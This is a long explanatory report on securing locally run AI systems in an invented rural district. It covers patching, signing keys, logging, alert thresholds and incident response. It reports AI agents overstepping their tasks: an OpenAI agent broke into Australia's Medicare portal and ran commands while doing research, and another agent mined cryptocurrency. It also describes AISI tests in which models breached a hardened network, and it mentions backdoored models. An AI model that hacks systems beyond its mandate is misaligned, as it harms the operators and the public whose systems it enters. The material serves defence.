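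*War Time Farm*, a Yanasa TV newsletter, describes an FBI advisory warning that ransomware groups might time attacks for planting and harvest. Ransomware hit six agricultural cooperatives during the autumn harvest of 2021, and further attacks in early 2022 could have disrupted planting. Attackers demanded nearly $6 million from one of the 2021 victims, NEW Cooperative in Iowa, which manages grain storage and feed deliveries.

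Doros Hadjizenonos of the security company Fortinet made the same point about South Africa, where forecasters expected a very dry spring in 2026. "The attackers want a target that can’t afford to stop," he told The Citizen in *Forget El Niño, South Africa's harvest faces a new threat beyond drought* (2026). Fortinet sells protection against such attacks, but the cooperatives' experience supports his point.

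The response to an attack can also cause an outage. After a break-in at the USDA in November 2026, the department reset its database passwords, and software for farm loans, payments and mapping went offline. Officials expected work to resume within days, but the delay held up loans and payments (IBTimes UK's *US Agriculture Department Hack Raises Fears Over Food Safety Data*). A district should therefore schedule risky maintenance outside planting and harvest weeks, and keep an emergency procedure for repairs that can't wait.

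### The public record

The main count of ransomware incidents comes from the Food and Agriculture Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Food and Ag-ISAC), an industry body through which companies exchange warnings. It recorded 167 incidents in 2023, 206 in 2024, 295 in 2025 and 227 in the first seven months of 2026, according to American Greatness' *Hackers Could Poison America’s Food Supply, GAO Warns, As Ransomware Attacks Soar* (2026). The victims ranged from small farms to large corporations, so the number of farms attacked can't be worked out from these totals. The Record noted that none of the 2023 incidents caused widespread chaos. The count also leaves out other kinds of attack, such as falsified sensor readings, which may go unrecognised because a farmer who lost a crop to one would probably blame the weather or the pump.

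Official reporting of cyber incidents in food and farming is weak even in the United States. CISA's *Food and Agriculture Sector* puts the number of US farms at about 1.9 million, almost all of them private. In a November 2026 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that attackers who controlled automated systems could leave crops "underwatered, overwatered, or improperly fertilized". MeriTalk reports that the Food and Drug Administration had no dedicated channel for food and farm companies to report cyber incidents. The USDA office responsible for the sector had nobody assigned to this work full time. The USDA rejected both of GAO's recommendations to it.

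American farms can report to the Food and Ag-ISAC, CISA or the FBI. *Perishable Security* (Sivesind, 2026) also describes a security guide that the Food and Ag-ISAC wrote for small and medium-sized businesses. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice, and the NFU heard of the cold-store attempts at a meeting of its potato and horticulture board. Elsewhere, a district may be able to report only to its ministry.

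### Limits that hold when the software fails

A plausibility limit is a range that ordinary software enforces whatever the model recommends. Suppose the crop on a 2-hectare field needs at most 8 millimetres of water a day. One millimetre on one hectare is 10 cubic metres, so the field needs at most 160 cubic metres a day. A pump that delivers 40 cubic metres an hour should therefore never run for more than four hours a day. If it ran for 24 hours, it would deliver six times the limit.

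An intruder who takes over the controller may be able to remove a limit in its software. A mechanical timer on the pump's power supply is safer because nobody can change it over the network, but a farmer must go to the pump to reset it in a heatwave. The timer can't stop an attacker from keeping the water off, so the system can also telephone the farmer when a field has had neither rain nor irrigation for two days.

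Authenticated sensors attach a code to each reading, calculated with a secret key and a running number, so the controller can reject forged or replayed readings. The controller can also compare the readings with the water meter to detect a probe that someone has moved. If the pump has run for two hours and the soil still appears dry, either the probe is wrong or a pipe has burst, and the pump should stop in both cases.

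Machines also need limits that work without a network. A driver should be able to overpower the steering motor by hand and cut its power with a switch. The FJD steering kit is added to an ordinary tractor, so a farmer can turn it off and keep working, though less precisely. A driverless machine needs an emergency stop and a speed limit in the motor's own controller. A drone should land when it reaches a boundary stored on board, and its tank should hold only enough for the field it is treating.

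The European Union will require manufacturers to do more of this work. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers connected tractors, sensors and farm software, and most of its rules apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Alto Adige's *Anche l'agricoltura nel mirino degli hacker, nuove regole Ue*. A district outside the EU can't rely on the law, but it can ask suppliers for the version they sell in Europe.

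A service that sends advice to many farmers should check a second source before it sends anything. It can compare a rain forecast with the national weather office's, call two traders about a price, and send an adviser to look at two fields before it announces a pest. Field visits may delay a warning by a day, which is acceptable for most pests. Frost warnings can't wait that long, so the service should check them by automatically comparing readings from different weather stations.

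Extension workers, the advisers who visit farms for a public service, should be able to stop a message or switch off a machine without asking the district office. This power should cover only stopping, so that an adviser with a grudge could delay a warning but couldn't send a false one to thousands of phones.

### A message with four times the label dose

Suppose the invented district's 40 farm-advice centres each have 250 farmers on a text-message list, or 10,000 in all. An intruder with a stolen login changes one figure in a draft text message about caterpillars in maize, so that the dose becomes 400 millilitres of an insecticide per 20-litre sprayer tank.

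The label of this invented product sets a maximum of 1 litre per hectare in 200 litres of water. That is ten tanks per hectare, with 100 millilitres in each. The message would result in:

400 ml per tank × 10 tanks per hectare = 4 litres per hectare

Suppose an AI advice service told 10,000 farmers to spray 4 litres of a pesticide per hectare when the label permits 1 litre. If one farmer in five followed the advice on half a hectare, 2,000 farmers would each buy and spray 2 litres instead of half a litre. Together they would spray 3,000 litres too much over 1,000 hectares. The excess could scorch the crop, leave residues in the food and poison the people who spray without gloves or masks.

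A program that compares each draft with a table of product labels would block a message whose dose exceeds the label limit. It must convert the units first, because a limit in litres per hectare cannot be compared directly with "40 capfuls per tank". A better design lets the model choose only the pest and the product, while ordinary software copies the dose from the table into a fixed sentence. Neither the model nor someone who edits its draft can then write a dose. Attackers would target the table instead, so a second person should approve every change to it.

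| Change to the message | Does the label check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Four times the dose | Yes |
| Correct dose, but for a crop the label doesn't cover | Yes, if the table lists crops |
| Correct dose, two days before harvest | Yes, if the table holds the waiting period and the farmer's harvest date is known |
| One spray too many, each at the correct dose | Only if the program remembers earlier messages |
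| Correct dose for a pest that isn't there | No |

The service therefore sends each draft to the advisers at the 40 centres two hours before it goes to the farmers. An adviser who was in the fields that morning and saw no caterpillars can stop the draft. Reading five drafts a week at three minutes each takes an adviser 15 minutes.

None of these checks would apply if the intruder sent the message from a separate phone under the service's name. A correction by text would then leave farmers with two contradictory messages that appear to come from the same sender. If two advisers at every centre each made 12 calls an hour, they would need more than ten hours to reach all 10,000 farmers. Local radio is faster, and the advisers can call the farmers who grow maize first. Before the season, the district can also give farmers a printed card that lists the maximum dose per tank for the few products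 they use and tells them to ring the centre if a message gives a higher dose.

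## Patching many scattered sites

The label check, the mediator and the login gateway, like the model server and the operating system, contain mistakes that somebody will discover after installation. The district therefore needs a routine for patching 200 machines, 30 of which connect only once a month.

### From release to installation

Suppose the developers of a model server publish version 15 because version 14 has a serious flaw. The technicians check their list of components to see which nodes run version 14. They download the new version, verify the developers' signature and install it on a spare clinic server at the district office, where they run their usual test questions. If it works, they sign it with the district's own key and put it on the update server.

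In a staged rollout, a few nodes get the update first. Ten pilot nodes near the office install it on Tuesday, and the other nodes that are online daily follow on Wednesday. The pilot group should include every type of hardware in the fleet. If a fault affects one node in ten, ten randomly chosen nodes have only a 65 percent chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Delaying an update to 120 nodes by a day adds 120 node-days of exposure. A faulty update that stopped all 120 from starting would be far worse, because three technicians making six visits a day between them would need 20 working days to repair the nodes.

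On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers all at once, because it didn't release that type of file in stages. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so somebody had to delete the file from them by hand. The company later introduced staged releases for these files.

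Each node makes its own checks before and after it installs an update.

| What the node checks | What the check prevents |
|---|---|
| The district's signature | Installing a stranger's software |
| The version number | Going back to a version with a known flaw |
| The expiry date on the list of current versions | Treating an old list as up to date |
| Free disk space and battery charge | A half-finished installation |
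| Whether the model server starts and answers | Leaving a broken version in place |

The node keeps two copies of its software. It installs version 15 over the unused copy and restarts from it, leaving version 14 untouched. If version 15 doesn't start or fails a test question, the node automatically restarts from version 14.

A successful download doesn't prove that the repair is working, because a program already in memory runs its old version until it restarts. The node should therefore report which version is answering requests. Technicians should also test the ports again, since an update can restore unsafe default settings, as Yarbo's did with its shared password. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends alerts for any change in a version or checksum. Technicians will expect these alerts during a rollout but should investigate them at any other time.

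Restarting also interrupts the service. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, note that factories delay or skip updates because installing them often means stopping production. A clinic can restart its server at night, but a farm may not want to restart a pump controller during a heatwave.

### Why going back is risky

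Version 14 is the last working version, but it also has the flaw, so an attacker may want a node to return to it. Rollback protection prevents this by refusing any version below a stored number. However, a node that raised that number to 15 immediately couldn't go back to version 14 if version 15 failed.

The node can wait until version 15 has worked for a week before it raises the lowest version number it will accept. During that week, an attacker who can make version 15 fail its tests can force the node back to version 14. The tests should therefore depend only on the node and not on a connection that an outsider could cut. If a fault appears after that week, the technicians must issue a version 16, even if it is mostly the old program with the flawed function removed.

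Model files need the same protection. If the district withdraws a poisoned adapter, the signature on the old file remains valid, so the node needs a minimum version number for the adapter too.

An attacker who controls a node's connection can also withhold updates, leaving the node running version 14 with no sign of trouble. To prevent this, the district can sign a short list of current versions, valid for a few days, and the node can warn staff when the list expires. For nodes that connect monthly, the list would have to last about 45 days, like their leases, so an attacker could hide a repair from them for six weeks.

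### Updates on a memory stick

Technicians can carry updates to sites with poor connections by copying the signed package to a memory stick. The node applies the same checks to the package as it would to a download. It should read nothing else on the stick, because a stick used at several clinics can carry malware between them.

Because the update is signed, the courier doesn't have to be a technician. A health worker who collects medicines from the district office every week could take the stick back and plug it in. The node can write a signed receipt to the stick stating which version is now running, and the health worker can return the stick on the next trip so that the office can confirm the update was installed.

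Software patches should be sent separately from model weights, because most flaws in a model server can be fixed without new weights. At 2 megabits per second, a 200-megabyte patch takes about 13 minutes to download, while the weights take hours. Some sites that seem to need a USB stick could therefore get the patch over a weak mobile connection.

### Who holds the signing key

A node installs anything that has a valid signature and a high enough version number. Someone who steals the district's signing key can therefore sign hostile software, call it version 99 and place it where nodes will fetch it. If nobody notices, it reaches the 120 daily nodes within a day, 170 nodes within a week and all 200 within a month.

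The thief can also stop the district from updating the nodes. Once the nodes have raised their minimum version to 99, they reject the district's version 16. The hostile software can also replace the key that the nodes trust. Technicians would then have to visit all 200 nodes, which takes nearly seven weeks.

The signing key should be kept off the update server, which is always online. If technicians keep it on a hardware token in a safe, an intruder on the server can withhold updates but can't forge them. The nodes can also require signatures from any two of the three technicians. One stolen token or one technician with a grudge is then not enough to approve a malicious update, and the district can still issue repairs while one technician is on holiday. Using a separate key for each kind of update limits the damage further, because someone who signs treatment guidelines can't replace the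 operating system.

None of this helps if an attacker alters the software before the technicians sign it. SolarWinds, for example, signed updates that attackers had already altered. The district also relies on keys it doesn't control, such as those of the publisher of its farm tablet app.

### The patch window for 200 nodes

The district's exposure to a flaw can be measured in node-days, where one node running the flawed version for one day counts as one.

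| Nodes | Patched on | Node-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Day 2 | 240 |
| 50 | Day 7 | 350 |
| 30 | Day 30 | 900 |
| 200 | | 1,490 |

The 30 worst-connected nodes make up 15 percent of the fleet but about 60 percent of the exposure. Patching the 120 daily nodes in half a day instead of two would save 180 node-days. If the technicians instead drove to the 30 remote sites, six a day from Thursday, they would finish the following Wednesday and save about 710 node-days, but every serious update would then take the whole team a week. If health workers carried the sticks and all 30 nodes had the repair by day 7, the district would save 690 node-days with hardly any driving.

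However, a node that is rarely online is also harder to attack remotely. If the weekly and monthly nodes stay online for one day each time they connect, and the flaw can be exploited only over the internet, then the daily nodes are reachable for 240 node-days, the weekly nodes for 50 and the monthly nodes for 30. The 30 monthly nodes would then account for less than a tenth of the exposure.

The better count depends on the flaw. If strangers can exploit it over the internet, the technicians should patch the 120 daily nodes first. If an attacker has to be in the building, as with the start-up flaw in NVIDIA's Jetson boards, the remote sites matter most. A visitor on the clinic's Wi-Fi or an infected laptop can attack a node even when the clinic is offline. When a remote node connects, it should contact only the update server until it has installed the repairs. Otherwise an intruder who gets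 in on the one day it is online may stay for a month.

### How long attackers take

Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, has measured the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw. It was 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019, 32 days for those in 2021 and 2022, and five days for those in 2023. Attackers never exploit most flaws, and the averages cover only those first exploited after a fix was released.

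| First attack | Nodes in the district still without the fix |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | 200 |
| Day 5 | 80 |
| Day 10 | 30 |
| Day 32 | 0 |

The district's schedule would have been fast enough for the average attack of 2022, but not for that of 2023.

AI is likely to shorten these times further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, equivalent to nearly sixfold growth in a year, and reports that two newer models have since exceeded that trend. These estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours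 or more.

The newest result, from 1 December, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that weren't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

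The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal services from the start, though without a login. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

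Few criminals can use these models without safeguards today, but open-weight models are catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best of them trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or restore its safeguards once it is released. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the test. Haigh expects open models with Astra's hacking ability during 2027, although AISI cautions that its July results don't show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

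Reports of real attacks support this, though in less detail. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. It also said that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and that the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper but gave the attackers no new abilities (IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*). A village clinic that closes its ports and installs old patches therefore still protects itself against much of what these attackers try.

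Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours. The district could do this only for its 120 daily nodes, and only by shortening the pilot stage to an hour or two. Often it can first disable the flawed function with a settings file of a few kilobytes. For example, a clinic can protect itself from the two most serious llama.cpp flaws by turning off the idle setting before an official repair exists.

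Faster patching also doesn't close every way in. In the NCSC's latest annual report, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*). Two of these, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, don't depend on an unpatched flaw.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into a public health service's website, and the agency that ran the site didn't find out for almost three months. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a portal where researchers look up combined statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

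According to OpenAI's email to the portal's operator, Services Australia, the agent made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records. The government called the impact minor.

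The documents that Australia's government released in November allow a precise timeline, set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
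| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |

Services Australia took more than five days, including a weekend, to act on the email, even though its security centre operates around the clock. The delay before the email was much longer. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's message, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the break-in "not super-sophisticated".

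The patch window normally begins when developers disclose a flaw. Here the flaw was in the agency's own old portal, so no supplier could have sent a fix, and the agency did not know it needed one. A district that writes its own retrieval program or record connection has the same problem. It should publish an address for security reports and have a technician check it every day, including weekends, which takes a few minutes.

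The Medicare portal was an old system separate from patient records, which limited the harm. After the breach, the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to the government's main open-data site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Retiring an old program removes the need to patch it, so a small team should consider this before taking on another update routine.

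OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. Its agents also carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. The agent went to the Medicare portal only to look for an answer, and none of these incidents required an attacker with a grievance against a health service.

### Four failures a year, or 200 at once

Suppose each of the 200 nodes has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, whether from an attack or a fault, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The expected number of failures is 200 × 0.02 = 4 a year. If all 200 instead share a flaw that has a 2 percent chance of stopping them all in a given year, the expected number is still 0.02 × 200 = 4.

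The two cases are very different for a team of three. Suppose a technician must visit each failed node, the team makes six visits a day, and a node that fails alone is working again after one day. If all 200 fail together, the last ones wait 34 working days and the average wait is about 17. In total, the nodes would lose 3,434 working days.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
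| Average number of failures a year | 4 | 4 |
| Share of years without any failure | 1.8% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | Below 1% | 2% |
| Average working days lost a year, all nodes | 4 | 69 |

The average number of failures is the same, but the shared flaw causes about 17 times as much lost service because the nodes have to queue for repair. It is also harder to plan for, since a district could run for 20 years without such a failure and conclude that it had no problem.

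The 2 percent figure is an assumption, as nobody appears to have measured failure rates for fleets like this one. A shared flaw would also rarely stop every node, because an attacker still has to reach each one, and closed ports, separate passwords and separate networks all reduce how many an attacker can reach. A faulty update would reach the monthly nodes last, so their poor connections might protect them by giving the technicians time to withdraw it.

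The district could reduce the risk by running different software on each half of the fleet. If each half has its own 2 percent chance of a shared failure, the chance of losing all 200 in the same year drops from one in 50 to one in 2,500, and the average loss falls from 69 to 35 working days a year. But the chance of losing at least one of the halves almost doubles, to 4 percent. The technicians would also have to test and sign two sets of updates. If that made them slower, each half would stay exposed for longer, and the 2 percent estimate would be too low.

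SentinelLABS found the same compression format on nearly half of the open Ollama servers it observed. Many operators have probably ended up running similar software without noticing. Scattered sites that run identical software can all fail at once, as a data centre can, but technicians have to repair them one by one.

### When a central provider fails

The best-known failure of a central health provider happened at Change Healthcare, an American company that passes insurance claims and prescriptions between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen login to enter a remote-access portal that didn't require a second login step. Nine days later they released ransomware, and the company disconnected its systems. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress he had decided to pay the $22 million ransom.

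Hospitals whose own computers still worked could no longer check a patient's insurance or get paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care. The company later estimated that the criminals had taken the data of about 190 million people.

Change Healthcare had far more money and staff than any district, and the criminals who attacked it didn't need an unpatched flaw to get in. The attack is strong evidence of how far a central failure can spread, but a single case can't show how often such failures happen. Local AI nodes would have done little to help, because hospitals can't approve insurance claims on their own servers.

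Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, took services offline on the evening of 26 November 2026 after detecting an attempted intrusion. The next day, nobody in the country could make a new claim for either of two major benefits, according to Cybernews' *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident*. Existing payments continued. The prime minister said the attack appeared to have used AI tools, but investigators had not published a finding.

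Central systems also fail without an attacker. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the software that manages network addresses at Amazon's cloud service disrupted many websites, including the learning platform Canvas, for about 15 hours. Amazon's engineers repaired it in one place, so customers didn't have to visit any machines. Across 200 sites, a 15-hour outage adds up to 125 days of lost service, counting nights. If technicians had to repair a shared flaw by hand, the same sites would lose 3,434 working days. The Microsoft failure that affected British surgeries in November 2026 was also a central failure without an attacker.

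A central outage is therefore usually shorter, unless criminals encrypt the systems or steal the data. Assuming a cloud provider patches its servers within a day, the comparison for the district looks like this.

| | Cloud service | 200 nodes with the same software | Two kinds of software, 100 nodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to one serious flaw | 200 site-days | 1,490 node-days | About 745 node-days, as the flaw affects one half |
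| Who repairs it | The provider, once | The district, 200 times | The district, 100 times |
| Effect of one stolen administrator login | Possibly every customer | One site, if each has its own password | One site, if each has its own password |
| When the connection fails | The service stops | The service continues | The service continues |

The cloud does better in the first two rows and local nodes do better in the last two. The second advantage of local nodes depends on how carefully the district manages its passwords, while the cloud provider's fast repairs are part of the service.

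The district could move the 120 daily nodes to the cloud and keep the other 80 local. This would remove only 240 of the 1,490 node-days, or 16 percent, because the sites that take longest to patch also have the worst connections, so a cloud service would work least well there. The main gain would be that technicians, with 80 nodes to look after instead of 200, could visit the 30 remote ones more often.

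## Detecting an attack, keeping the service running and assigning responsibility

Services Australia learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal only because OpenAI reported it. Fast patching doesn't remove an intruder nobody has noticed. The district also needs records that can reveal a break-in, a way to treat patients while a node is down, and a clear idea of who must act.

### What a node should record

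The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to collect at least logins, resource use, connection problems and errors. It also recommends collecting data about the model, such as the number of requests it receives, its confidence, its response time and the actions it takes. Most warning signs can also have harmless causes.

| What the node records | What it may reveal | Harmless cause of the same sign |
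|---|---|---|
| Logins, including failed ones | A stolen password | A nurse back from leave who forgot hers |
| Checksums of software, model and guideline files | Tampering | An update |
| Number of requests | An outsider using the model | A vaccination day |
| Confidence and response time | An altered model, or a hidden miner | A new kind of question, or a hot room |
| Actions that the mediator refused | A hidden instruction in a letter | A badly worded question |
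| Network addresses contacted | Data theft or mining | A supplier's new update server |

Confidence is a number that software calculates from the scores a model gives its possible answers. It is a weak signal for detecting an attack, because a model with a backdoor can recommend a wrong dose with high confidence.

Network traffic can reveal problems that do not show in a model's answers. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), describes an AI agent that began mining cryptocurrency in 2025 without being told to. Its developers noticed because of unusual network activity.

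The log that goes to the district office should contain times, counts and checksums but no questions or answers. Otherwise it would become a second store of patient data.

### Logs that wait for a connection

A node that connects once a month must keep its log until it next connects, and an intruder will want to edit that log. The Canadian Centre recommends signing logs and storing them until the node can send them.

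One method gives each log entry a running number and a code, which the node calculates from the entry, the previous code and a secret key. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. An intruder who controls the node could use the key to recalculate the codes, so every midnight the node derives a new key from the old one by a calculation that can't be reversed, then erases the old one. The district office holds the starting key and can work out the key for any day, but an intruder who arrives on day 20 can't forge the entries of day 19.

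The intruder can still delete old entries, which leaves a gap in the numbering, or write false ones from day 20 onwards. The log is therefore most useful for dating the break-in.

Even a month's log is small. If a node writes 1,000 entries of 200 bytes a day, 30 days of entries take up 6 megabytes, which a 2-megabit-per-second connection can send in 24 seconds.

### Why an attack on a model looks like an ordinary error

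Suppose a clinic's assistant answers 1,500 questions a month and gets 4 percent of them wrong. That is 60 wrong answers a month on average, and the number would usually vary between 45 and 75 by chance. A backdoor that corrupts five more answers a month would raise the average to 65, well within that range.

Harmful advice can also appear without an attacker. NCSC-IE cites the Tessa chatbot, which the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended in 2023 after a move to generative AI led it to give harmful dieting advice. Investigators blamed too little testing after the change. Models can also become less accurate when patients, crops or equipment change, a problem known as drift.

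Sorting errors by subject is more useful than counting them. Five wrong answers out of 1,500 attract no attention unless, for example, all five give the wrong dose for the same brand of medicine. Nurses therefore need a quick way to report a wrong answer, such as a button that saves the question and the answer on the node, so that technicians can look for clusters. Nurses may still miss wrong answers that look plausible.

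### An alert rule and its false alarms

Suppose the number of requests each of the district's 200 nodes handles per day is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The technicians want an alert when a node handles unusually many requests, because an outsider may be using it. Each alert takes 15 minutes to check.

| Alert when a day's requests exceed | False alarms a day, all nodes | False alarms a year | Technicians' time per day | Extra requests needed to trigger it on an average day |
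|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 4.6 | About 1,660 | 68 minutes | 41 |
| 160 | 0.27 | About 100 | 4 minutes | 61 |

The lower threshold would take a three-person team more than an hour a day. If intruders misused four nodes a year and the rule caught all four, only about one alert in 400 would be real. With the higher threshold, about one in 26 would be real, but an outsider who sent 50 requests a day would usually escape notice.

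CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. It warns that false alarms distract staff and lead to further mistakes.

Combining two signs works better. Suppose a node contacts an unfamiliar address for a harmless reason on 1 percent of days, independently of how many requests it handles. An alert that requires both more than 140 requests and an unfamiliar address would then give about 17 false alarms a year. But it would miss an intruder who only asks the model questions.

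Real request numbers are less regular than this. A vaccination campaign raises them at 60 clinics at once, so the technicians need a calendar of such events. A new administrator account or an unexpected checksum should prompt an immediate call, however many requests there are.

Alerts from the 30 nodes that connect monthly may reach the district office weeks late. The Canadian Centre advises small organisations to let simple rules isolate a device automatically. False alarms would isolate each node about once every two years under the 160 rule and eight times a year under the 140 rule. An attacker could also trigger the rule to shut down a clinic's assistant. Automatic isolation should therefore cut only the node's outside connections and leave the guideline assistant running for staff, unless the software or model has changed.

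### Responding to a break-in at one clinic

Suppose the district office receives an alert that a settings file on one clinic's server changed overnight, when no update was due. The technicians should have a written procedure for this, with names and phone numbers, and a printed copy should hang beside the server.

| Step | What happens at the clinic | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the node | Unplug the network cable and leave the power on | Nurse, by phone |
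| Switch to the manual procedure | Take out the paper forms and printed guideline | Senior nurse |
| Preserve evidence | Save a list of running programs and open connections, then take the server away | Technician on site |
| Revoke access | Cancel the server's keys and accounts and the nurses' passwords | Technician at the office |
| Restore a known version | Install the last approved software on a spare server | Technician on site |
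| Recheck decisions | Review treatment since the break-in | Nurse and district doctor |

The nurse leaves the power on because a restart clears the computer's memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's program. Unplugging the network cable stops the intruder from using the server but not from using stolen passwords elsewhere. A second technician should therefore begin cancelling access while the first is still driving to the clinic.

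The senior nurse must be able to switch to paper without asking permission. If the AI assistant saves three minutes per patient and the clinic sees 40 patients a day, working without it takes two extra hours, so the clinic may have to postpone routine check-ups. Staff also forget how to work by hand, so CISA recommends keeping up manual skills. A teacher can continue the lesson without the AI tutor. A farmer needs to know how to open the irrigation valve by hand and where the handle is kept.

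A team without forensic training can preserve evidence most easily by taking the whole server away, but this works only if the office has a spare. If intruders attack several clinics at once, the technicians may have to copy one server's disk and erase the other servers to restore service sooner.

The log shows an unknown login on the Sunday evening nine days before the alert. The clinic uses its two backup disks on alternate days, so both contain data saved after the intruder arrived. The technician can install clean software from the district's signed copy, but the patient data may include false entries. A third disk, updated once a month and kept at the district office, would give the clinic an older copy for comparison. Before reconnecting the server, the technician must also close the route that the intruder used.

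The review of decisions has to start from the time of the unknown login, because the alert came later. The clinic was open on six days in that period. If nurses approved ten medicine changes a day, they must check 60 changes, which takes five hours at five minutes each. They should begin with changes for small children and pregnant women, and changes to medicines for which a small error is dangerous. Then they should check visits where the assistant gave advice but changed nothing, because the mediator has no record of a changed entry for them. If the clinic can't tell which visits these were, it may have to review all 240 visits.

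### Official advice in Canada, Ireland and the United States

Three sets of voluntary government advice cover much of this work. None includes evidence that operators who followed it suffered fewer or milder attacks.

| | Canada | Ireland | CISA and partner agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 July 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 3 December 2025 |
| Main readers | Anyone who runs AI on local devices | Public bodies | Operators of essential services such as water |
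| Form | Three pillars and a four-question exercise | A risk assessment, and guidelines with seven principles | Four principles |
| Most useful part for a small operator | The exercise | Questions to put to suppliers | Advice on false alarms and manual control |

The Canadian Centre's three pillars are protecting against adversarial use of AI, protecting AI systems, and protecting users and business processes. In practice, they cover detecting attacks, securing devices and models, and keeping people in control when AI fails. The centre suggests that operators start with one real device and answer four questions about it. The answers for a small farm's irrigation controller might look like this.

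| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the device decide on its own? | When to open the valve, and for how long |
| What inputs influence it? | The soil probe, the weather forecast and settings from the district |
| What happens if it fails or someone takes it over? | The field floods or dries out |
| What is the fallback? | A timer on the pump, and a farmer who opens the valve by hand |

A farmer and an adviser can do this in half an hour without technical knowledge. They may find that the probe is easy to move or that only one person knows how to work the valve.

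The rest of the Canadian guidance is harder to put into practice. It gives small and medium-sized organisations separate advice only on detection and monitoring, where it suggests products such as Microsoft 365 Defender and Elastic Cloud. These need licences, and some need a steady connection, which the district's worst-connected nodes don't have.

Ireland published its risk assessment and guidelines together, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption* (2026). The assessment recommends settling who is responsible before an AI system goes live, listing what is at risk, adding AI to existing security procedures and then choosing protective measures. It also found that few organisations monitored AI specifically, but only 12 of the 77 people sent the survey replied. The respondents came from eight government departments and four agencies, so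 the results are weak evidence about village clinics.

NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) phrases its advice as questions, such as whether an operator has tested its kill switch and agreed with the developer how to cooperate during an incident. Its two worked examples involve very different amounts of work. In one, a department gives 500 staff a supplier's browser-based assistant, trains them, runs a four-week pilot and reviews the logs monthly. In the other, a department hosts an open model for the public and has a dedicated engineering team, outside testers and yearly penetration tests. The invented district also hosts its own models, but it has no such team.

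CISA wrote its principles with Australia's cybersecurity agency and seven other bodies, including the Canadian Centre. The principles cover operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. They are to understand AI, check whether it suits the task, set up rules and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It also recommends first asking whether an established tool would do the job, which might lead a farm to buy a timer instead of an AI system. Security companies, including Darktrace and Fortinet, contributed to the document, though this advice does little to promote their products.

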